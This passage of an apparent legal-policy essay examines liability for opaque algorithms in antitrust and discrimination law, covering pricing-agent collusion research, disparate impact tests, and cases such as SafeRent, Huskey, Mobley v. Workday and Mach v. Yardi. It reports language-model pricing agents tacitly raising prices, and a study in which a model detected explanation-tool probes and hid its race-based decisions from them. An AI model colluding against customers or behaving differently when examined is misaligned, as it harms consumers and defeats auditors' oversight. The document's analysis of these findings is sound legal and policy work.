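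Evidence from other industries is mixed. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that mark-ups grew faster at American firms that adopted AI pricing, although firms with growing market power may be more likely to adopt it. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that pricing software makes rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower them in a downturn. So a company can have a good reason to buy such software even if it does not expect to collude.

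### What legal scholars propose

Legal scholars identified the problem before most of these experiments were run. In *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller* (2016), Salil Mehra argued that software makes tacit collusion easier because it detects a rival's price cut quickly and responds without human impatience or error. He also thought that antitrust law's focus on human agreement and intent was poorly suited to automated sellers.

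Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke (2017) described four scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*. In the "messenger" scenario, people agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as Topkins did. In "hub and spoke", competitors rely on one vendor's algorithm. In "predictable agent", each firm separately adopts a program that reacts predictably to rivals, knowing that this will probably soften competition. In "digital eye", the owner supplies only a goal, such as profit, and the program learns to collude tacitly. A predictable agent may leave evidence of the firm's intent even without an agreement, but a digital eye may leave no evidence of either intent or agreement. The digital eye is therefore the antitrust version of Bathaee's trader, whose neural network was given only the goal of making money.

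Michal Gal argued in *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements* (2019) that existing law can reach some of these cases through plus factors, as in the Atlantic City case. She looked for avoidable steps that make coordination easier and have no good business reason. For example, a firm might make its algorithm easy for rivals to read, or choose the same algorithm as its rivals even though a better one is available. This approach works when managers took such steps, but it does little about the two petrol stations, whose owners each bought an ordinary program and kept it private.

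Joseph Harrington's proposal would cover pricing systems that learn to avoid competition on their own. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), he argued that the law prohibits agreements largely because nobody can observe a manager's strategy, such as a plan to punish price cuts. Courts instead look for the communication that usually accompanies it. Because a program's strategy can be examined, Harrington proposed prohibiting certain pricing rules, whether or not firms had agreed to use them.

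Regulators would first need to know which rules to prohibit. Harrington suggested running learning programs in simulated markets and comparing those that reach high prices with those that compete. A feature common in the first group and rare in the second, such as a particular way of punishing price cuts, would be a candidate for prohibition. An investigator could then look for that feature in a company's code, or feed the program different market data and see what prices it sets.

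The second method could work even on a program that nobody can explain. Calvano and colleagues found punishment by forcing a price cut and recording the response, which requires access to the program but no understanding of how it works. Technical opacity is therefore a smaller obstacle here than it would be for a rejected mortgage applicant. A fair test would still be difficult because collusion depends partly on the opponent. A program might collude with the station across the road but compete against the investigator's software. With a language model, the investigator would also need the original prompt, the stored notes and the same version of the model.

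A rule would also have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since a seller that matches a rival's price cut may only be trying to keep its customers. Some recent laws and bills instead restrict information exchange between algorithms or require them to act independently. Hartline, Wang and Zhang argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) that such rules conflict with learning itself. They prove that in some games, programs that make full use of their own results inevitably generate useful information about one another, even if they exchange no messages. The proof covers specially constructed games and a broad class of learning programs, so it doesn't show that every pricing market has this problem. But it is a reason to prefer rules about how a program sets prices over rules that forbid any implicit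 flow of information.

Sceptics question whether a new rule is needed. Ulrich Schwalbe argued in *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion* (2018) that coordination without communication is harder for algorithms than many lawyers assume. Lee summarises later work showing that prices can look collusive because programs experiment too little, and that programs become more competitive if they also learn what they would have earned at other prices. High prices caused by poor learning still harm customers, but competitors could exploit those prices, and a company that noticed would have a reason to replace the program.

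The sceptics' case was strongest when the only evidence came from slow Q-learners. Language models can raise prices within 300 periods without training for the market. But laboratory markets are still very simple, and the results vary widely by model. The research supports treating autonomous collusion as a real possibility in markets with few sellers, but not as the normal result of using pricing software.

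### Whether a company can lawfully choose a program that will collude

Suppose two competing petrol sellers never contact each other. One, the owner of a single station, buys a language-model pricing tool in good faith. She asks the model whether it would collude and receives a reassuring answer, as Fish and colleagues did when they asked GPT-4. The other, a chain across the road, tests several pricing programs against copies of the software its competitors probably use. It finds that one program keeps prices near the monopoly level, and installs it.

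Section 1 of the Sherman Act treats both companies alike because neither has made an agreement. The chain knows what its program will probably do, but that knowledge is no more an agreement than a human manager's hope that a rival will follow a price rise. Because section 1 requires an agreement, the chain has a lawful route to high prices under that section, and it would have one even if its program were completely transparent.

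The chain's test results could still matter if there is evidence of contact between the companies, because they would help show that the chain had a motive to collude and knew what its rival's cooperation would be worth. They could also matter under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), a federal appeals court held that the commission needed evidence such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason to condemn pricing practices that firms had adopted independently. A report showing that the chain picked its program because the program avoided competition might supply that evidence, but the owner who never tested would have no such report.

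This gives companies a legal reason not to test, but they also have strong commercial reasons to test. In Lee's experiment, four of the 20 markets with only Gemini models got stuck at a price of 3.00, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. A large retailer would want to discover such a fault before letting a model set its prices. If it tests for everything except the effect on competition, a court might reasonably ask why. A small shop that relies on a vendor's assurances has a better excuse for not testing.

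The US Department of Justice has warned companies about this kind of ignorance. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad, then the official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, addressed companies that do not understand their own pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said, in a passage that Fish and colleagues quote. But Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*, a law firm's summary of the speech, reports that prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed. The warning gives companies a reason to examine their software, but it does not make tacit collusion a crime.

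The chain's plan also has an economic weakness, because one company cannot keep prices high by itself. In the German study, margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted the software. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini started and settled at the highest prices, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek because they charged slightly less. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts. Both agents earned more than they would have under competition, but the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more than the other, which kept its price higher. A company that chooses the program most inclined to raise prices may therefore benefit its rivals more than itself.

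A seller could more plausibly deny collusion if its pricing program ignored competitors' prices altogether. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, write that tacit collusion through an algorithm is attractive to sellers because opacity "affords plausible deniability". In their mathematical model, ignoring rivals' prices when estimating demand sometimes leads to high prices, but not reliably. Sellers in the model that take rivals' prices into account earn more than those that don't, and once every seller does so, prices become competitive.

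The chain could keep prices high more reliably by persuading its competitor to install a compatible program. But if the two companies agreed to use compatible programs to keep prices high, their agreement would violate section 1.

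## Discrimination law: proof of intent and proof of effect

An opaque model protects a company better against a disparate treatment claim than against a price-fixing claim, because a disparate treatment claimant has to prove why the company made its decision. Many American claimants can instead allege disparate impact, which does not require proof of the company's reasons.

### How an opaque model defeats a claim about intent

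Companies rarely admit to discriminating, so courts let claimants prove it indirectly. Under *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a rejected job applicant first shows that they were qualified and that the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for the rejection. The applicant wins by persuading the court that this reason is a pretext for discrimination. Many courts follow similar steps in lending cases.

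Claimants usually expose a pretext by finding inconsistencies. A manager may have given different reasons at different times, or approved a white applicant with the same record. Software that scores every application the same way leaves few inconsistencies to find. A mortgage lender can truthfully say that it rejected an applicant because the score was too low. The applicant then has to show why the score was low and, unless race itself was an input, that somebody at the lender wanted it to be low.

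Someone may well have intended the discriminatory effect. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) uses the term "masking" for hiding a discriminatory aim behind choices about data. A manager at the mortgage lender who wanted fewer Black borrowers could train the model on records from branches where Black customers had defaulted unusually often. She could leave out rent payments, which would have identified reliable borrowers among people with little credit history. She could also define a "good" borrower as one who bought other products from the lender, if she knew that white customers bought more of them.

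Masking is a form of disparate treatment, and the lender is liable if the applicant can prove it. Proof is difficult because each choice has a plausible commercial excuse. The lender might say that the branch records were the most complete, or that rent data cost too much. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* describes the technology in such cases as a tool for people who already mean to discriminate.

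The manager could do this with a simple scorecard, but the scorecard would show how many points an applicant lost for living in a particular postcode. A neural network can combine hundreds of harmless-looking inputs into a rough proxy for race. The opaque model therefore hides the result of her choices, but it does not hide her e-mails about them.

Explanation tools may not reveal masking either. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model that classified criminal defendants as high-risk purely by race. When the model recognised the artificial test cases that explanation tools generate, it used an irrelevant feature instead, so the tools often reported that feature as the reason for its decisions. Its decisions about real people still differed starkly by race, and anyone who compared them would have noticed.

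Explanations of a model's predictions can be unstable even when no one is trying to deceive. *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), an article on credit pricing, trained a model repeatedly on different random samples of mortgage data. The model relied on different inputs each time, although its predictions were similar overall. A lender could truthfully say that its model ignores a suspicious input even though other inputs lead to similar predictions.

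Barocas and Selbst think that discrimination by data mining is almost always unintentional. If so, most disparate treatment claims over models would fail because nobody intended to discriminate, and only a few because the model's opacity hid the intent. An outsider can't easily tell these cases apart. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court gave this difficulty as one reason to allow disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, since they let plaintiffs counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quotes this passage in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), in a case described below.

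### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The Supreme Court first accepted discrimination claims based on effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required a high-school diploma for jobs that people without one were already doing well. In 1991, Congress wrote the test for these claims into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, in the University of Miami Law Review, describes the test's three steps.

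The claimant begins by identifying a specific practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. Suppose an employer's screening model chooses 150 of 500 white applicants for interview and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio of the second to the first is 0.67. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is generally evidence of an adverse effect.

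The ratio alone doesn't show whether the gap could be chance. If both groups really had the same prospects, the best estimate of their shared selection rate would be 250 out of 1,000, or 25%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two rates would typically vary by luck, is then:

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.027

The actual gap of 0.10 is about 3.7 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 3,800 times. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated gaps of more than two or three standard errors as suspicious. The other rows of this table show that the two measures can disagree.

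| White applicants chosen | Black applicants chosen | Ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.67 | 1.2 |
| 15,000 of 50,000 | 14,500 of 50,000 | 0.97 | 3.5 |

The second employer's large gap could easily be due to chance, but the third employer's small gap almost certainly isn't. Software that screens applicants for many companies produces samples as large as the third employer's.

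None of this arithmetic requires anyone to explain the model. It needs only the decisions and each applicant's race.

The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that can't explain its own model can still support this defence with statistics showing that people with high scores performed better at work. Barocas and Selbst worry that this makes the defence too easy, since a model trained to predict job performance will usually predict it to some extent. If courts accept accuracy as a justification, an opaque model raises the risk of losing an effects claim by less than in the expected-liability calculation, so opacity is worth more to the company.

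The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would serve it equally well with less effect on the protected group. An expert with the employer's data might train a second model that is just as accurate and chooses 132 white and 118 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.89. Again, the expert needs data more than an explanation of the original model. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that such alternatives often exist and that companies should have to search for them. An employer that never searched may argue that it never refused an alternative, which gives companies another reason not to search.

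### SafeRent: a score without an explanation

Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women with housing vouchers, applied unsuccessfully for homes in Massachusetts. They blamed a score produced by SafeRent, a company that screens tenants for landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, they alleged that the algorithm relied on factors that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. They also objected that it weighed credit history but ignored the vouchers, which guaranteed landlords part of the rent.

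SafeRent replied that it only scored applicants and left the decision to landlords, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. In 2023 the judge allowed the Fair Housing Act claims to proceed. Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represented the applicants, explains that the applicants had adequately alleged that landlords relied solely on the score. The judge dismissed the applicants' claims under a state consumer protection law.

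SafeRent kept its formula secret, but the applicants could still sue because they could challenge the score by pointing to the kinds of information it used and to its omission of their housing vouchers. That omission resembles the manager's decision to leave out rent payments in the masking example, but the applicants did not have to prove that anyone at SafeRent intended it to discriminate.

The parties settled for about $2.3m, without an admission of fault. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) defines one settlement class as Black and Hispanic voucher holders who were refused housing in Massachusetts because of their score. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders, and landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher, according to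 Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Those limits still apply in late 2026. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the score was justified.

### Huskey: an algorithm that nobody could identify

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, the plaintiffs knew even less about the software. A storm in 2022 tore the roof covering off Riian Wynn's Illinois townhouse and three neighbouring ones. Wynn, who is Black, and a white neighbour both filed claims with State Farm the same day. Wynn alleges that her claim took about three months longer than the neighbour's, required more paperwork and paid for less of the damage. She and Jacqueline Huskey, another Black policyholder, blame software that State Farm allegedly uses to pick out suspicious claims.

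Their lawyers supported the complaint with a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest.

| Experience reported | White customers | Black customers | Probability that the gap is chance, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim processed within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| Asked for additional material | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| At least three interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

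The last result is not statistically significant at the 5% level that researchers normally use. State Farm also objected that the survey might not have accounted for other differences between the customers, such as the kind of damage they suffered.

Judge Virginia Kendall of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled in September 2023 that these objections could wait. The plaintiffs needed a plausible disparity, a specific policy and a causal connection between them. She accepted the decision to automate claims processing as the policy, without requiring a more precise description. She based the causal connection on the plaintiffs' allegations that machine-learning systems, especially anti-fraud systems, are prone to bias. This was generous, since a general tendency of the technology is weak evidence about State Farm's own software. But she recognised, as the Third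 Circuit did in the Atlantic City case, that plaintiffs can't describe a secret system before they have seen any evidence. She dismissed other parts of the suit for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

Secrecy caused more trouble once discovery began. A hearing in February 2024 revealed that the plaintiffs did not know whether any of the alleged tools existed. The judge supervising discovery wrote that he didn't know either and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. He told the parties to identify the tools before exchanging large volumes of documents about them, and postponed the company's claims statistics to a later phase.

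The plaintiffs had meanwhile subpoenaed Salesforce, Duck Creek and five other companies. Another judge put those subpoenas on hold in April 2024. In January 2025 the court granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel the discovery the plaintiffs wanted. Discovery was still ongoing in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists no later ruling on the merits.

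State Farm may have no discriminatory algorithm, or no algorithm at all, and human adjusters could have caused the disparities. In an effects claim, the plaintiffs do not have to prove why State Farm treated them worse, but they still have to connect the disparity to a particular practice. That practice is hard to find when a company spreads its claims handling over several vendors' products.

### Mobley: the missing evidence of effect

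*Mobley v. Workday* is the most advanced test of an effects claim against hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday rather than the employers. One rejection reached him at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied, and the court accepted this as a sign that software had made the decision.

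Mobley originally alleged intentional discrimination too, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that claim in 2024. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that his disparate impact claims over race, age and disability went forward. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but allowed Mobley to argue that it was the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

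In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over, and more than 15,000 joined the age claim. New plaintiffs added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In June 2026 the judge let the California-law claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state.

Two rulings on evidence in May 2026 may matter more than the growing number of claims. Workday had tested its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused, finding the data privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing to gain the same protection.

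Practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that fear of litigation discouraged testing for bias. A company can get around this problem by testing under its lawyers' direction and fixing what it finds. But it can also find a serious bias, leave it in place and withhold the results from a plaintiff who needs to prove what the company knew. Plaintiffs in an effects claim don't have to prove knowledge, and they can run their own tests if they obtain the hiring records.

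The other ruling concerned access to the records. Magistrate Judge Beeler found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand the data from them. Some customers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. But Judge Beeler ordered Workday to hand over official reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its hiring and the reports could show whether it knew about disparities.

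In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group of older applicants and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. Employers choose whether to switch those features on. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data produced in discovery did not include it. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

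Mobley needs to know whom the software scored, whom it rejected and how old they were, but that information is scattered among hundreds of employers. He does not have to explain why the software rejected anyone. Dividing information between a vendor and its customers can therefore weaken an effects claim in a way that a neural network's complexity does not.

Workday may be right that its tools played little part in most of the rejections. It says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But this comparison is weak, since people join such a lawsuit because employers have rejected them. A proper test would compare how often each group of employers rejected older and younger applicants.

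HR Dive reports that Workday also argues that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that reading. If accepted, this argument would end the age claim regardless of the data, but the claim remains in the case for now. If a higher court sided with Workday, older applicants would have to prove intent.

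### Deliveroo: a system that ignored the reasons

A company can also defend an automated system by saying that the system treats everyone alike because it has no information about them. An Italian court rejected this defence on 31 December 2020. Deliveroo, the food delivery company, ranked its riders in Italy by how reliably they worked their booked shifts and how often they worked at busy times. Riders with better rankings could book shifts earlier each week. A rider who cancelled at short notice could fall in the ranking, whatever the reason for cancelling.

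Three trade unions sued in Bologna, arguing that the system indirectly discriminated against riders who had gone on strike by penalising them. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. The judge agreed, finding that the system put strikers at a disadvantage by treating them the same as riders who were sick or did not feel like working, and that Deliveroo had not justified this.

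Deliveroo also could not defend itself by saying that its system did not take account of the reasons for absences, because the company had chosen to run it that way. It already made exceptions for some absences, such as those following an accident at work or a technical fault, so it could have made others. The judge ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000.

Deliveroo's ranking system ignored relevant information, which is different from being impossible to explain. The reasoning in the case would still apply to many opaque systems, because it treats the choice of what a system considers as the company's own decision. The unions did not have to show that Deliveroo wanted to punish strikers. EU law can also help claimants when a company's criteria are themselves obscure, as the Court of Justice held about pay in *Danfoss* (1989).

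### The argument that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) disputes the idea that algorithms are bad for people who suffer discrimination. It points out that human minds are opaque too. A recruiter who rejects a Black candidate may lie about the reason or may not know it, and nobody can rerun the decision with a white candidate who is otherwise identical.

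"Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms" divides an automated system into two programs. The "trainer" uses past data to produce the "screener", which scores new applicants. The screener may be too complicated to explain, but people made the important choices when they set up the trainer. They chose which outcome to predict, which inputs to use and which past cases to train on. An investigator can examine each choice, retrain the system with a different one and see how the results change.

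Suppose the mortgage lender trained its model to predict profit instead of default. An expert could retrain it to predict default and find that many more Black applicants would qualify with hardly any more defaults. That result would be strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. It might also help prove intent if e-mails showed that managers had seen the same comparison and chosen to predict profit because of the effect on Black applicants. No comparable test exists for a loan officer who relies on instinct.

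Kleinberg and colleagues say their argument holds only if the company keeps the data and a record of its choices, and claimants or regulators have access to them. The American cases suggest that this condition is often not met. Huskey's lawyers spent years trying to find out which tools State Farm used, and Mobley's could not obtain the test results or most of the applicant data. The argument is right about what a well-documented algorithm makes possible, but it depends on rules about records and access that the law only partly provides.

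Retraining a model also suits claims about effect better than claims about intent, because it can show how much a choice of data harmed a group but not whether the person who made that choice was careless, prejudiced or simply interested in profit.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate impact rules and to begin removing those rules where possible. The order can't repeal a statute, so its effect varies by area of law.

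| Law | Who must comply | Federal change | Can private claimants still sue over effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Recipients of federal money | The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules in December 2025 | No; the Supreme Court ruled this out in 2001 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | The CFPB removed it from Regulation B in July 2026 | Uncertain |
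| Fair Housing Act | Landlords, home lenders and others | The housing department proposed deleting its rules in January 2026 | Yes |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employers | The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) closed its investigations in September 2025 | Yes |

The change is greatest under Title VI. A police department that uses Justice Department money to run an opaque prediction program no longer has to justify any unequal effect under Justice Department rules. Residents cannot sue over unequal effect themselves, because *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) left such claims to the government. To sue, they would have to prove intent, as they would under the Constitution.

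The written rules of employment law have changed less, but the EEOC has closed its disparate impact investigations. One of them concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver, who had complained that Amazon's delivery quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this was worse for women. Cross sued the agency and lost in November 2025, because the court found that she had no standing to challenge its priorities. Maatman and colleagues report that the judge suggested she sue Amazon directly.

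A private lawsuit is a poor replacement for EEOC enforcement when the employer uses secret software, because the EEOC can demand records before anyone files a suit, whereas a private claimant usually has to wait for discovery. The EEOC had also supported private cases. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to have his suit dismissed and cited its own guidance on algorithms, which it later deleted.

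Weaker enforcement makes opacity more attractive even if the law stays the same. If less public enforcement halved the mortgage lender's chance of losing an effects claim with either model, its net gain from opacity in the earlier calculation would rise from $5.8m to $7.3m. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reduced public enforcement by telling its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact.

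### The case for requiring intent

Supporters of the retreat argue that disparate impact law causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. According to the executive order, it practically forces employers to consider race and balance their workforces by race, because any difference in outcomes exposes them to a costly lawsuit. Their best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because hardly any Black candidates had scored high enough and the city feared a disparate impact suit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them.

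An employer that finds a ratio of 0.67 in its screening model faces a similar problem. It risks an effects claim if it leaves the model unchanged, but if it raises Black applicants' scores to close the gap, it treats applicants differently by race. The employer is safer choosing between two models that ignore race before it uses either, but it needs legal advice and good data to do that.

Supporters also point out that Title VI and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act do not mention effects, and they think agencies had no authority to add an effects test. They object that a company can be held liable for inequalities it did not create, such as differences in wealth or schooling. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court warned that careless use of disparate impact could lead to racial quotas, and it required plaintiffs to prove that the defendant's own policy had caused the disparity.

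Critics answer that AI is a bad reason to abandon effects claims. In Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag*, Bains, who worked on AI and equity in the Biden administration, says that most evidence of biased AI concerns race and gender, citing job tools that screen out women and hospital algorithms that recommend less care for Black patients. He expects state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to take over some of the work. AARP, which represents older Americans, has filed a brief defending disparate impact in the Workday case, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

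The supporters' strongest points are about fairness to employers and apply to any selection method, including a written exam. They don't address the problem of proof that opaque models create. New Haven's officials left a public record of why they threw out the exam, so the firefighters could prove intent. A company that hides its aim in its choice of training data may leave no such record, and without an effects claim, its victims may have no claim they can prove.

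### Texas and other states

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show that intent. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act. A company has 60 days to fix a violation before it faces penalties, which can reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed.

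An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Businesses objected to the cost and uncertainty, and the sponsor replaced that version with a narrower bill. Supporters can say the narrower bill punishes people who misuse AI without making every developer responsible for statistical differences. It leaves existing discrimination law in place, so a Texan can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII.

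The Act's intent requirement, like any other, gives an advantage to a company that masks its aim, but two provisions reduce that advantage. The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, outputs and known limitations, so secrecy offers little protection. A company also has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, which gives it a reason to test, whereas under most intent requirements it is better off not finding out. Neither provision would help the mortgage applicant much, because a federally insured bank that follows the banking laws is treated as complying with the Act's discrimination rule.

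Other states have moved in the opposite direction. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

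The Illinois rule removes the advantage of hiding intent because claimants don't have to prove it. Connecticut's narrower provision stops employers from blaming the software, but claimants who allege disparate treatment there still need evidence of why the employer rejected them.

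## Evidence, missing records and the burden of proof

A claimant whose suit survives a motion to dismiss can demand evidence about the system that harmed her. An engineer examining the system can usually find out whether one hotel's data affected another hotel's prices, but may not be able to say why a model rejected a mortgage applicant.

### What a claimant can ask for

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
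|---|---|---|
| Source code | Which data the program reads and which fixed rules it applies | Much of a learned model's behaviour comes from training, not from the code |
| Training data | Which past cases shaped the model and which groups they left out | The vendor may hold the data, or nobody may have kept them |
| Design documents and e-mails | What managers wanted and which alternatives they rejected | Managers may never have written their reasons down |
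| Vendor contracts | Who holds the data and who can override the system | They rarely describe how the model reaches a decision |
| Test results | What the company knew about the system's effects | Lawyers may have made them privileged, as at Workday |
| Runs on altered inputs | Whether changing one fact changes the outcome | The expert needs the version that made the decision |

Tests that alter a model's inputs provide the most useful evidence when nobody can explain the model. Suppose the applicant's expert takes 1,000 rejected applications from Black borrowers and replaces each postcode with one from a mostly white district where incomes are similar. The model then approves 90 of them. When the expert uses postcodes from other mostly Black districts, the model approves 10. The difference suggests that the model penalises people for living in Black neighbourhoods, and the expert can obtain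 this evidence without knowing how the model works internally.

The test can understate the problem, because the model may also infer the neighbourhood from the branch where the borrower applied. The applicant needs the e-mails to show why the lender used postcodes, because the test can't show that.

### Mach v. Yardi: what the source code settled

Source code was much more useful in *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach summary judgment, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025). Victor Mach and Chelsea Stephney sued Yardi and several property managers in a California court in February 2024. They alleged a "give to get" deal, in which landlords gave Yardi confidential rent data knowing that it would use the data to recommend rents to their competitors.

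In October 2024 the two sides agreed to address only one question at first, whether Yardi's Revenue IQ software used one customer's pricing data to calculate recommendations for another. Yardi gave the plaintiffs the source code, and experts examined it. Yardi (2025) says it had asked the court for the chance to show how the program worked.

Judge Michael Markman ruled for the defendants on 6 October 2025, in an order attached to Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025). Landlords enter their own rents, but he found that the program was "not capable" of using those entries to recommend rents to other landlords. A landlord typically picks three to five other properties to compare with each type of flat. Yardi collects rents for its database partly by having agents phone landlords and pretend to be looking for a home.

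The judge accepted that information obtained through such calls could be both public and commercially sensitive. But a landlord who is tricked by a call has not agreed to share anything, so the calls were evidence against the alleged agreement.

One optional feature was less clear-cut because it predicts how many of a landlord's flats will be available in 30 days using weights based on nationwide trends that include prices. The judge found nothing to connect the rents that landlords entered with the recommendations their competitors received. But source code can show that a program applies a stored weight without showing which data produced that weight, so a product that relied more on machine learning would have been harder to clear by reading its code.

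The plaintiffs then argued that the landlords had accepted an invitation to adopt a common algorithm, whatever data it used. Judge Markman replied, drawing on the Ninth Circuit's ruling about the Las Vegas hotels, that separate software licences did not amount to an agreement among landlords.

Openness helped Yardi. The judge called its "forthright decision to produce its source code" critical, and the case took 20 months from complaint to ruling. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, by contrast, the parties were still arguing about which tools existed more than a year after the suit began. Inside Class Actions concludes that vendors can defend themselves by showing early that they don't pool customers' data. That advice is useful only to a vendor whose code supports its case, since one that does pool confidential data has a strong incentive to resist disclosure.

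Yardi also relied on the same code in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, the similar federal case in Washington state, but it has not ended the case (Dixon, 2025, *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*). In February 2026 Yardi opposed further discovery because the renters had not identified what else they might seek (Law360, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*). The judge has since largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and let the renters seek evidence from landlords (Law360, *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*).

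The Ninth Circuit said that competitors can break the law by all agreeing to follow a vendor's recommendations. Such an agreement would appear in landlords' e-mails or testimony rather than in the software's code. Judge Markman found no evidence of one, but the first phase of discovery in his case had concentrated on the software. The plaintiffs had agreed to that limit, which suited their original theory much better than their final one.

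### Trade secrets and protective orders

Yardi volunteered its code, but many companies object that their code or scoring formula is a trade secret. American courts seldom treat this objection as decisive. The Supreme Court observed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege, so a judge weighs the claimant's need for the information against the harm disclosure would cause.

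The usual compromise is a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence and what they may do with it. The order might allow only the claimant's outside lawyers and named experts to read the code, on a computer without an internet connection. The judge can first read especially sensitive material privately. Cofone and Strandburg point out that such orders also prevent future applicants from gaming the formula, since they never see it.

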